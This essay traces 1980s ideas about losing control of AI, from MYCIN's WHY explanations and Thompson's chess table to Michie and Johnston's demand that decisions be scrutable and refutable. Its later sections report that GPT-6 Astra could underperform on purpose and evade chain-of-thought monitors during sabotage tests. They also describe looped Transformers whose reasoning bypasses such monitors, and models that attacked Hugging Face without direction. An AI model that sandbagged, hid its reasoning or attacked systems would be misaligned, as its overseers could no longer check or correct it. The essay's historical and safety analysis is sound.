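# Loss of control and rules for dealing with machines: the ethical limits proposed for AI in the 1980s

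## AI at the start of the 1980s and the warnings it inherited

Loss of control, in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), means that people depend on a machine they can no longer understand, correct or stop. During the 1980s researchers, engineers, philosophers and lawyers described several ways this could happen and proposed rules to prevent it. Some rules applied to the machine, such as the demand that a program explain its conclusions. Others applied to the people who build it, work beside it or live with its decisions. The machines were modest by later standards, and most of the worries predated the decade. A mathematician had published one in 1960 and a computer scientist another in 1972. In June 1972 ten men also met for five days beside an Italian lake and drew up a list of such worries.

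### Expert systems and the question "why?"

In the 1980s "AI" mostly meant programs that manipulate symbols according to rules written by people. British researchers often called the field "machine intelligence". It included robots, machine vision and programs that handled ordinary English. From the middle of the decade it also included a revived interest in neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no written rules. Companies mostly bought expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists to reach a conclusion in a narrow field. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* calls these rules "rules of thumb". Its examples include R1, which checked customers' orders at the computer maker DEC, and MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections.

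Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, follow MYCIN through a consultation about a patient's blood culture. The program has to name the bacterium, which it labels ORGANISM-1. Three rules form a chain:

- RULE027 gives the organism's relation to oxygen. Here it indicates, with a strength of 0.8, that the organism is "facultative", meaning that it grows with air or without.
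- RULE037 gives the family. If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and facultative, and if the patient did not catch it in hospital, then there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.
- RULE003 gives the name. If the blood came from a sterile source, and some member of the family matches the organism in its relation to air, then there is evidence of strength 0.9 that the organism is that member.

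MYCIN works backwards from the question to the facts. To identify the organism, it tries RULE003, which requires its family. To find the family, it tries RULE037, which requires four facts. Three are already on record, one of them supplied by RULE027. The fourth is missing, so the program prints question 15 of the consultation, which asks whether the infection was acquired in a hospital.

A rule's strength, called its "certainty factor", measures how strongly the specialists would believe its conclusion if its conditions were definitely true. When the conditions are less than certain, MYCIN multiplies this factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. RULE037 has a factor of 0.8, so if the oxygen finding has a certainty of 0.8 and the other three facts are certain, the rule supports the family at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

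Instead of answering question 15, the doctor may type WHY. The program restates the query in full and prints "This will aid in determining the category of ORGANISM-1". It then lists the three conditions it has already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow, with its strength and the label RULE037. If the doctor types WHY again, the program explains that it needs the category "in order to determine the identity of ORGANISM-1" and prints RULE003. The command HOW shows how the program reached a finding. For the oxygen finding, it displays RULE027 and its figures, 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. For the Gram stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

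During the consultation, MYCIN's explanation facility uses a stored tree of the program's goals, with the rules it tried for each goal and whether they succeeded. The WHY command reads the tree upwards and HOW reads it downwards. The designers built every rule from a library of 60 standard components and gave the components English templates, so the program can print any rule as a sentence. Darlington (2008) cites a study in which physicians ranked explanation as the most important requirement for a program that gives medical advice. MYCIN's explanations accurately listed the rules it used but left out the medical reasons for them, so a doctor who typed WHY never learned why an infection caught outside hospital should point to one family of bacteria. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* locates that justification in models of disease that underlie the rules but are not stated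 in them.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers built around logical inference instead of arithmetic. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software engineering, user interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a British name for expert systems and related programs. That same year the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to put machine intelligence to military use. If the plans succeeded, programs would move from medical consultation to settings where users had no time to type WHY and read an explanation.

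### Wiener on speed, Weizenbaum on programs nobody understands

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, had worried about automatic machinery since the 1940s. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, quotes his 1950 warning that a group of people might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, addressed a different danger. He attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and the reassuring conclusion that they could intervene and change its course whenever they liked.

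Wiener's counter-example was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which weights would have fitted the games won better than the games lost, and resumed with those weights. After ten to twenty hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener granted that people could probably understand any machine eventually. But a machine that works much faster than they do may finish its task before they understand what it is doing, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

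Wiener's argument centres on feedback. People steer by acting, seeing the result and acting again, so a switch that stops the machine is of little use to someone who does not know when to throw it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles and motor nerves cannot stand because he receives no signal of where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory run by a program for maximum output. The owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

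Checkers was weak support for such a large claim, since the programmer only lost a game and could have pulled the plug at any move. The bottle factory is a better example because it requires neither learning nor high speed. The owner has half a year to act but lacks information about what is happening. Wiener's danger therefore depends on how fast the machine acts relative to how fast information reaches someone who can intervene, and even a slow machine can do damage before a badly informed owner responds. More time alone would not fix the second problem in the example, which is that someone had told the program to make as many bottles as possible, and this was never quite what the owner wanted.

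Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, began thinking about the subject after people confided in ELIZA, a simple conversation program he wrote in the mid-1960s. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, cited Wiener's article but attributed the problem to the way large programs are developed. Some programs rest on a theory that users can check. Programming errors aside, a user who doubts a result from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, is disagreeing with mathematics that he can check himself. Governments and armed forces, however, relied on what Weizenbaum called "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. These systems had no underlying theory to check, and most of their programmers had moved on to other work by the time the systems came into use.

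Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter titled "Incomprehensible Programs". In the introduction, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he wrote that people who rely on autonomous machines must be able to explain to themselves what the machines do and how, or their reliance rests on despair or blind faith. Better engineering would not have satisfied him, because he also held that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can perform them.

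MYCIN does not fit neatly into either of Weizenbaum's categories. Anyone can read its rules one at a time, which was not true of the Pentagon's patchwork programs, but they are rules of thumb and do not follow from a theory as Mathlab's results do.

In January 1980 one of Weizenbaum's own students continued the argument. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, pointed out that nobody can call a system incomprehensible without saying to whom. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and obscure to the analysts who have to modify it. By "system" Rosenberg meant the people as well as the machine, so she expected little from the technical remedies of the time, such as tidier programming styles and proofs that a program meets its specification. These could make a program clearer without showing how anyone had decided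 that it was an answer to the problem. Her central claim, about trust, was that people who cannot follow a complex system must either do its work themselves or go along with its output, and that in practice they often go along. The claim is plausible, but she based it on the literature on technology and society and her knowledge of programming, and did not measure how often this happens.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

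A meeting held from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como, is evidence against popular histories that present Weizenbaum as the only dissenter in a complacent profession. It took place four years before his book. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) documents the meeting from the Foundation's archives and the papers of the British researcher Donald Michie.

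Michie had called the meeting. He had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the war, moved into genetics, and by 1972 directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh. He was joined by John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name; Cordell Green of Stanford, who wrote the outline of the discussion; Peter Landin of Queen Mary College; John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University; Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto; Peter Will of IBM; and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth participant was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a private interest in the subject, whom Michie invited as "lay assessor".

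William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, was staying there, and her husband had insisted to the Foundation that she was a bona fide member of the conference, but Olson listed her with the wives as a "non-conferee". Green's outline omits her, and nobody can now tell what she contributed.

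Preparations had taken almost two years, and the subject shifted in that time. In April 1971 Michie wanted to discuss the "social responsibility" of the researcher, and all his headings were threats: lost jobs, damage to people's image of their own intellect, and military dangers. By June 1972 the title used the phrase "social implications", and the agenda allowed for benefits. The reading he chose included a paper by his friend I. J. Good on the "ultraintelligent machine" and Weizenbaum's article, then only weeks old. It also included an essay by the psychologist Richard Gregory, a former colleague at Edinburgh who did not attend. Gregory argued from the history of engineering that inventions have consequences nobody would expect. Horse-drawn buses, he wrote, had led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. In a long example about a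 machine judge, he added that some consequences cannot be measured at all because they are moral.

Michie nevertheless began with a questionnaire. Each participant received two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. On a scale from five to fifty years, they estimated when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence and when the first significant industrial spin-off would appear. They also chose between atrophy, enhancement and no effect as the future of human intellectual and cultural life. The last question was whether the risk of an ultimate "take-over" was significant. Michie later sent the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published a graph of their forecasts, though he conceded that the method had limits.

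Green's outline lists more specific risks than a take-over. People might suffer a "loss of freedom" as decisions passed from them to machines, and a "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems". Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. Political megalomaniacs might find the machines useful, and so might democratic governments inclined to detect, persuade and coerce their citizens. The outline also predicted cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. It mentioned people "merging" with computers into "mixed societies", but did not list this as a danger because the group could not agree whether it would be good or bad.

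Against the megalomaniacs, the group proposed political measures. The state could monitor large databases and control access to them, and someone could identify the critical links in society that needed watching. For systems that had grown too complex to understand, the group proposed more research, into "program-understanding-programs" and "system-understanding-systems". In November Michie added two ideas, auditing procedures for computer programs and programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. Weizenbaum's article, which Michie had put in the reading, opens with a caricature of the usual essay on computers and society, in which the writer admits some dangers, prescribes a technical fix for each, and leaves the reader to infer that only computer scientists can protect the world from computers. The proposal for program-understanding programs comes close to that caricature.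 It was also a sensible research idea, but anyone who used such a program to understand another would have to trust its account of the other program.

The group then signed a conclusion acknowledging "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" of computing and automation. They asked for no action, reasoning that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree". Balfour had doubted all along whether the moment was right. McCarthy said it was too early to speculate, although the speech he had drafted for the meeting predicted that AI would let people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did then.

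Powell calls the plea of "too early" disingenuous, and the documents support her, since people who fill in forecasts up to fifty years ahead and list half a dozen dangers plainly do not think it too early to speculate. She also suggests that Michie was motivated by fear for his funding. When he settled the final agenda, he knew that the mathematician James Lighthill was completing a report for the British government that would steer money away from work like his. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, mainly that benefits entered the programme while the threat to his funding grew. Powell leaves it to further research how fear for funds and faith in the science combined in each participant. Michie's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a wish to bury the subject. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, though Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for it. He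 tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He eventually turned to people outside the field, the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, whom he later put on the board of the Turing Institute, the AI laboratory he set up in Glasgow in 1983.

The Foundation's records also list McCarthy as an expert speaker at the meeting. Margaret Boden had written in a history of AI that he refused to join, which supported the older story. Weizenbaum was therefore the field's most public critic in the 1970s, but far from its only one. Before his book appeared, prominent colleagues had already listed incomprehensible systems and the transfer of decisions to machines as dangers. He and the Serbelloni group disagreed mainly about what to do. Weizenbaum wanted to rule out some uses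 of computers, while the group wanted research to continue and the precautions to come later. Michie, who had done more than anyone to get the dangers discussed, reviewed *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 and accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy".

### Five ways to lose control

Green's outline already distinguished the transfer of decisions from the inability to understand a system, and Michie's "take-over" differs from both. The debates of the 1980s dealt with five situations. They are easy to confuse because in each, people end up with less control over a machine than they intended, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

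Weizenbaum worried about opacity, where people cannot follow how a system reaches its results and so cannot tell a sound result from a faulty one. They may still be able to switch the system off but see no reason to. An explanation facility is a remedy for opacity if the explanation suits the person reading it.

Lost skill can be a danger even when the machine is simple and well understood. When a machine has done a job reliably for years, the people who are supposed to take over when it fails have had no practice. Nobody at Serbelloni listed this danger, although the questionnaire's item about "atrophy" came close.

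The problem in Wiener's case is lack of time. Even if the operators are experts and the program is fully readable, the damage is done before they have judged what is happening. A page of reasons cannot help them if it takes two minutes to read and they have only thirty seconds.

Superior intelligence raises a harder problem, since the machine would surpass people in the abilities they need to check it. In his paper, Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Wiener remarked that masters wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence does not go with complete subservience. No machine of the 1980s came close to superior intelligence, so people had to argue about it without actual cases.

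People can surrender their judgement to a machine even when nothing technical prevents them from questioning or overruling it. They may simply stop doing so, or their institution may hand the decision to the machine outright. Rosenberg quotes Weizenbaum's complaint that no human is then responsible any longer for "what the machine says". Explanations are a weak defence, because a doctor can type WHY, glance at the printout and accept the diagnosis anyway, so the remedy has to be a rule about who decides.

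One kind of loss of control can lead to another. Rosenberg argued that opacity pushes people into trusting a system on insufficient grounds, which is already a surrender of judgement. A doctor who has trusted a program for ten years may then no longer be able to make the diagnosis without it.

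## Systems too opaque to supervise, and the demand that they explain themselves

Donald Michie, who had called the Serbelloni meeting, returned to the problem of opacity twelve years later in *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984), a book for general readers. He and Johnston argued that engineers designed computers to get the most out of the hardware, and that if this continued, people would be unable to control the machines of the 1990s. They wanted designers to put the operator's understanding first, even if that made the machines somewhat less efficient. Their main example was a chess program that played one ending perfectly but could give no reason for any of its moves.

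### Thompson's table

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories took the program to a computing conference in Toronto. It played an ending in which one side has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. In theory the queen's side wins from all but a few starting positions, and a master can ordinarily force the win against anyone. Thompson had no complete set of rules for the ending, so he had the computer work out the best move in each of the roughly four million possible positions. It worked backwards, finding for each position the best move that could have led there, and stored the results in a table. Michie and Johnston compare this to a schoolchild who finds square roots hard, so she squares every number she is likely to need and looks up the roots in her list. During a game, the program found the current position in the table and made the move stored beside it.

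Thompson gave the program the rook, the losing side, and invited two International Masters to beat it: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the champion of Canada. Neither could win, even after many attempts, although every position they faced was winning. Players of this ending learn never to separate the king and rook, because the rook seems to need the king's protection from the queen. The program repeatedly separated them, and each time this delayed defeat as long as possible. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but Thompson could only tell them that the move was in the table. A chess master would explain a move by its purpose, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, but the table contained no purposes, risks or plans.

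Michie and Johnston expected such tables to spread because computer memory was getting cheaper fast. They thought a table of facts would do little harm. A chemist who asked why a mass spectrometer reading pointed to a certain compound would learn only that the table listed it, and might be annoyed enough to work out his own theory. A table of actions worried them more. They imagine two supervisors who must step in if an automatic system in a factory or an air defence network goes wrong. The system does something as strange as separating king and rook, and the supervisors must decide whether it has found a clever solution or broken down. If they consult the table, they find only the same action. People can usually tell when a policeman directing traffic is drunk, but Michie and Johnston ask what the supervisors of a computerised air traffic system would do if it sent East Coast flights to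 Dallas for no visible reason.

Thompson's chess table differs from these cases because it covered every position that could arise, so anyone who trusted the computation could trust the move without understanding it. An air traffic table would not cover every storm and failed radar, and the people who compile it may make mistakes. Berliner and Day would have been wrong to think the separated rook was a blunder, but a supervisor who suspects one of these systems of a mistake might be right. He needs a way to tell a brilliant action from a faulty one, which a good record in ordinary cases does not provide.

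### The human window

A program that keeps a record of its calculations can be just as hard to follow. Thompson's program Belle played complete games of chess and could beat 499 out of every 500 players in the world. It contained little chess knowledge, but before each move it examined several million positions that might arise later. Michie and Johnston call this method "look-ahead" and the use of tables "look-up". Look-up needs an enormous memory and very little calculation, while look-ahead needs the reverse. If someone asks why a look-ahead program chose a move, it can print its whole analysis as a branching tree of moves and replies, but the tree may contain a million positions, or a hundred million.

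A later chapter gives estimates of human mental capacity that can be used to work out how long a person would need to read such a tree. One estimate is 18 discriminations, or yes-or-no distinctions, a second during intellectual work. If a reader needs one discrimination per node and never rests, a tree of a million nodes takes 1,000,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 55,600 seconds, or about 15 hours, and a tree of a hundred million nodes takes about 64 days. Michie and Johnston put the error in their estimates at around 50 per cent, so the real rate could be between 9 and 27 a second, and the smaller tree could take from 10 to 31 hours.

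Assuming one discrimination per node understates the reader's work, because nobody can judge a chess position with a single yes or no. A reader could save a great deal of time by skipping most of the branches, but the quickest guide to which branches matter is the program's own scores, and these are part of what the reader is trying to check.

Michie and Johnston argue that people can follow a program only if it uses about as much memory and calculation as a person would. They call this narrow band between the two extremes the "human window". A program's place on this scale is separate from how much it can do.

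The idea must involve more than amounts of memory and calculation, however, as the book's own figures show. By those figures, a person can take in 30 bits of information a second and store 10¹⁰ bits by the age of 50. An entry in Thompson's table, with the squares of four pieces and a move, takes roughly 30 bits. Someone could therefore learn all four million entries in about 46 days, using about one per cent of the available memory. They would then play the ending perfectly but still be unable to explain it.

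The form of the knowledge matters as well as the amount, and Michie and Johnston required a program to hold its information as concepts its users already have. They thought rule-based expert systems were a start. They had little faith in adding a friendly display to a program that worked in some other way. They compared this to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who hoped to see the Eiffel Tower, which is below the horizon and so can't be seen from there even with a telescope.

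Their example of too much information was the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The shift supervisor, Bill Zewe, remembered that just about every alarm on one panel had come on. James Higgins, an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Congress that he completely missed a sign that some hydrogen had exploded because so much else was going on. President Carter's commission concluded that the operators had acted inappropriately out of confusion and turned an incident into a serious accident. A committee under Thomas Malone that studied the human side of the accident reported that the mass of displays, warning lights and printouts had made it impossible for an operator to detect a fault and choose the right response.

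The accident is only a loose parallel to the search tree, because nobody in the control room was asking a program for its reasons. Each alarm reported a separate fact about the plant, and the operators received them all at once. A display that put the urgent alarms first might have helped them without changing the machinery behind it, although Michie and Johnston thought little of such repairs in other cases. The accident is good evidence for the more limited claim that people who receive more data can make worse decisions.

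The book also has a broader theory, that a society's control over its surroundings depends on the ratio of comprehension to complexity. Technology raises both, but Michie and Johnston believed that complexity had begun to grow faster than comprehension within the previous ten years. They blamed this imbalance for much of the economic stagnation of the time, arguing that fewer people were producing things and more were trying to keep track of what was going on. They offered no way to measure either quantity, and economists had other explanations for the stagnation. The theory does explain why they most feared an "ultra-clever" machine, which commercial pressure had tuned to do its task efficiently and in a way nobody could follow. They thought people would meet such a machine before the ultraintelligent one I. J. Good had written about.

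### Rules for systems that people must supervise

Michie and Johnston's basic rule is that a system's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable". A decision is scrutable if people can examine the reasons for it, and refutable if they can show that those reasons are wrong. For instance, an officer who receives a computer's warning of Russian missiles must be able to find out what the warning is based on before he acts.

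In their book, Michie and Johnston demand clarity only where a problem is so hard that a person and a machine have to solve it together, and where lives or the management of the economy depend on the result. If a program schedules a job better than the project's director could, he has little wish to know how it works, and they see no harm in leaving it opaque.

In those cases Michie and Johnston held that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". On the opposing view, which they called "technomorphic", machines and brains have different strengths, so the best method for one will differ from the best method for the other. A programmer therefore has no reason to copy the defects of the world chess champion Anatoly Karpov, who could not hold a million positions in his head, or of meteorologists, who cannot solve differential equations in theirs. Michie and Johnston agreed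 that this was right for anyone who cared only about using a machine efficiently. But they replied that someone has to supervise the machine, and that the sacrifice in performance was affordable because computers, unlike people, kept getting cheaper.

They also proposed a rule that teams of factory robots should communicate aloud in synthesised voices, so that supervisors could hear what was happening, rather than by wire, radio or infra-red beam, which people cannot perceive. Work at Edinburgh had shown that this was feasible. The idea would work for a handful of machines, but fifty robots talking at once would give the supervisor the same trouble as the alarms at Three Mile Island.

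Finally, they suggested that authorities might one day refuse to certify a computing system if large numbers of people depended on it and its strategies were too complex to follow. Their precedent was car inspection, which at first covered only whether a car was safe to drive and later also covered noise and poisonous fumes. The book gives no test for clarity equivalent to measuring noise with a meter. A plausible one would be to plant faulty decisions among sound ones and count how many the operators catch in the time they would have in real use.

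Michie had been working towards these rules for some time. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) wrote that machine learning usually aims for information that is more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper and faster to deliver, and added that users should be able to understand it. Michie (1983) brought the subject to policymakers in *Mismatch between machine representations and human concepts*, a report he wrote with Danny Kopec. The Commission of the European Communities published it in a series on science and technology policy, with the subtitle "dangers and remedies".

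The subject did not attract the interest he had hoped for, and Vlaanderen (1994), in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, complained that writers on AI still paid it little attention. She studied the engineers who build expert systems. They have to turn a specialist's knowledge into a form that a program can use, and they find that the two forms do not match. But she rejected the idea that a program should work as a person does, which she called the "imitation fallacy". She pointed out that nobody calls a hammer an artificial fist, and that tools often do better by working on different principles. She asked only that a program and its users be able to exchange information in a form that suits both.

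Her more modest requirement has the advantage that an answer can be refuted even if the method is completely obscure. Anyone who doubts one of the schoolchild's square roots can multiply it by itself, without knowing how the computer found it. Where such a quick check exists, a supervisor does not need to see the reasoning. Michie and Johnston's demand is most compelling for decisions that nobody can check in time, such as an order to ground an aircraft.

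Rosenberg, who argued in her 1980 MIT thesis that incomprehensible systems force people into unjustified trust, gives a reason to doubt that certifying programs would be enough. She wrote that organisations often change a problem to suit a computer. They leave out whatever they cannot express in a program, and may keep only the symptoms of the problem that were easy to code. An inspector could then understand every line and still fail to see that the program solves the wrong problem. Users who believe that it solves the original problem cannot make sense of it either. Rosenberg called such a system "functionally incomprehensible".

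Rosenberg was also concerned about responsibility. Large systems often grow by small additions over many years, until nobody can be called their author and even a minor change is risky. Some people had suggested that the computer should share responsibility for the decisions it helped to make, but she could not see what this would mean to the people affected. Michie and Johnston's rules assume a designer who could have built the system differently, but her account suggests that there may be no such person to instruct by the time an inspector arrives.

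### The price of clarity

Michie and Johnston call clarity a sacrifice, but one of their own cases suggests that it can increase output. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated steel mill at IJmuiden, and output fell. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the way the mill's workings were presented to its operators. The operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs, and they could no longer see the steel strip because the new design enclosed it. They stood back from the process, intervened late, and sometimes left the control positions empty. The mill was less productive than plants with traditional controls. A more understandable system might have run the rollers less efficiently in theory but still produced more steel, because the operators would have used it properly.

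Chess programs let researchers study a machine's performance by itself. A neural network processes a position in successive layers of calculation, and researchers can test how accurately they can recover a human concept from the numbers in each layer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which account for the network's superior play. This fits the technomorphic view that the best method for a machine is not a human one, although it does not prove that a network restricted to human concepts would play worse.

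The mismatch is far from total. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless showed that many human concepts could be recovered accurately from its network. Some of these concepts are evidently useful for playing chess well, whether the player is a person or a program.

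Keeping a language model's reasoning readable can now take more computing power. Many of today's models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, the "chain of thought", goes back through all the model's layers to produce the next step, and people or monitoring programs can read it. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) describes an alternative called the looped Transformer. It passes the data several times through the same block of layers and writes nothing down between passes, so that part of the reasoning never becomes text. According to the studies Kahn cites, such a model can match a standard one with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

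OpenAI used the technique in part of its model GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers told critics that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the safety specialists Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might take the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard that specifies in technical detail how readable a model's reasoning must be. Such a standard would be close to the certificate that Michie and Johnston imagined, and it would need a similar test.

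The economic half of Michie and Johnston's argument has held up less well. They expected the savings from cheaper computers to pay for clarity, and computers did become far cheaper. But many businesses now complain about the cost of using the most advanced models, so a method that halves the computing bill is hard for a company to refuse, even if it hides the model's reasoning. Hidden reasoning also appeals to companies because it makes their models harder for competitors to copy.

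### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts

Michie and Johnston wrote that the machine's mental structures must change because people's cannot. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could adapt instead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

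For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rejects. The network represents every position in these lines as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers defined a concept as another list, *v*, that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones. They found it by solving this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

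Here *z*⁺ is the preferred line and *z*⁻ is a rejected one. The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at each step of the preferred line as in the rejected one. For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

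The researchers then discarded more than 98 per cent of the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they kept a concept only if they could use examples of it to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Next, they compared the numbers the network produces for AlphaZero's games with those for games between human grandmasters. If the human games could account for a concept just as well, it was probably not new, and this test removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

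Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles built around three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or explained the moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
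|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first placed it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move lured the pawn forward and exposed Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. Like the separated king and rook, the plan breaks rules that every strong player has learned. The grandmaster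 who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The study tested only four players and had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also simply have learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who constantly search for unusual ideas. Even so, the results count against Michie and Johnston's flat statement that people cannot adapt. Berliner and Day had only an opponent's baffling replies to learn from, whereas these players could study selected examples of one idea at a time.

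The result is less reassuring for the supervisor of a power station, who is not a world champion and does not have hours to spend on each problem. The great majority of the candidate concepts also never reached the grandmasters. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and a grandmaster can learn to predict its moves without learning to notice when one is wrong, which is what Michie and Johnston meant by refuting a decision.

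### Readable reasons and real ones

An expert system such as MYCIN printed the rules it had used, so people had good reason to believe its explanation as far as it went. A language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. The text helps produce the answer, but the model may also rely on calculations that never appear in it, and it may learn to leave things out.

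Several OpenAI researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

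Most of these findings come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do rather than how it usually behaves. OpenAI rates Astra as better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI's internal monitoring covers chains of thought as well as actions. If the flags in the simulation came from a similar system, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning had become harder to read. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

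Imperfect explanations can still be useful when people have something to compare them with. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. The investigators could check the text against an attack that had already taken place. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a system before it acts has only the text and whatever independent measurements he can get in time.

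Michie and Johnston's rule for factory robots is more relevant to this problem than their rule about explanations. They wanted the robots to speak aloud instead of using wires or radio, so that supervisors would hear the signals the robots actually acted on. A robot that spoke aloud but also kept a radio link could send its important messages unheard. The looped part of a Transformer is a similar channel within a single model, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought cannot follow what passes through it.

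## Operators who lose the skill to take over

A supervisor who can read every step of a program's reasoning may still be unable to take over when the program fails, because he has not done the job himself for years. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained how this happens. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, such as power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She was not writing about AI, but most of her argument depends much more on how people learn, remember and pay attention than on what kind of machine they are watching.

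### From operating to watching

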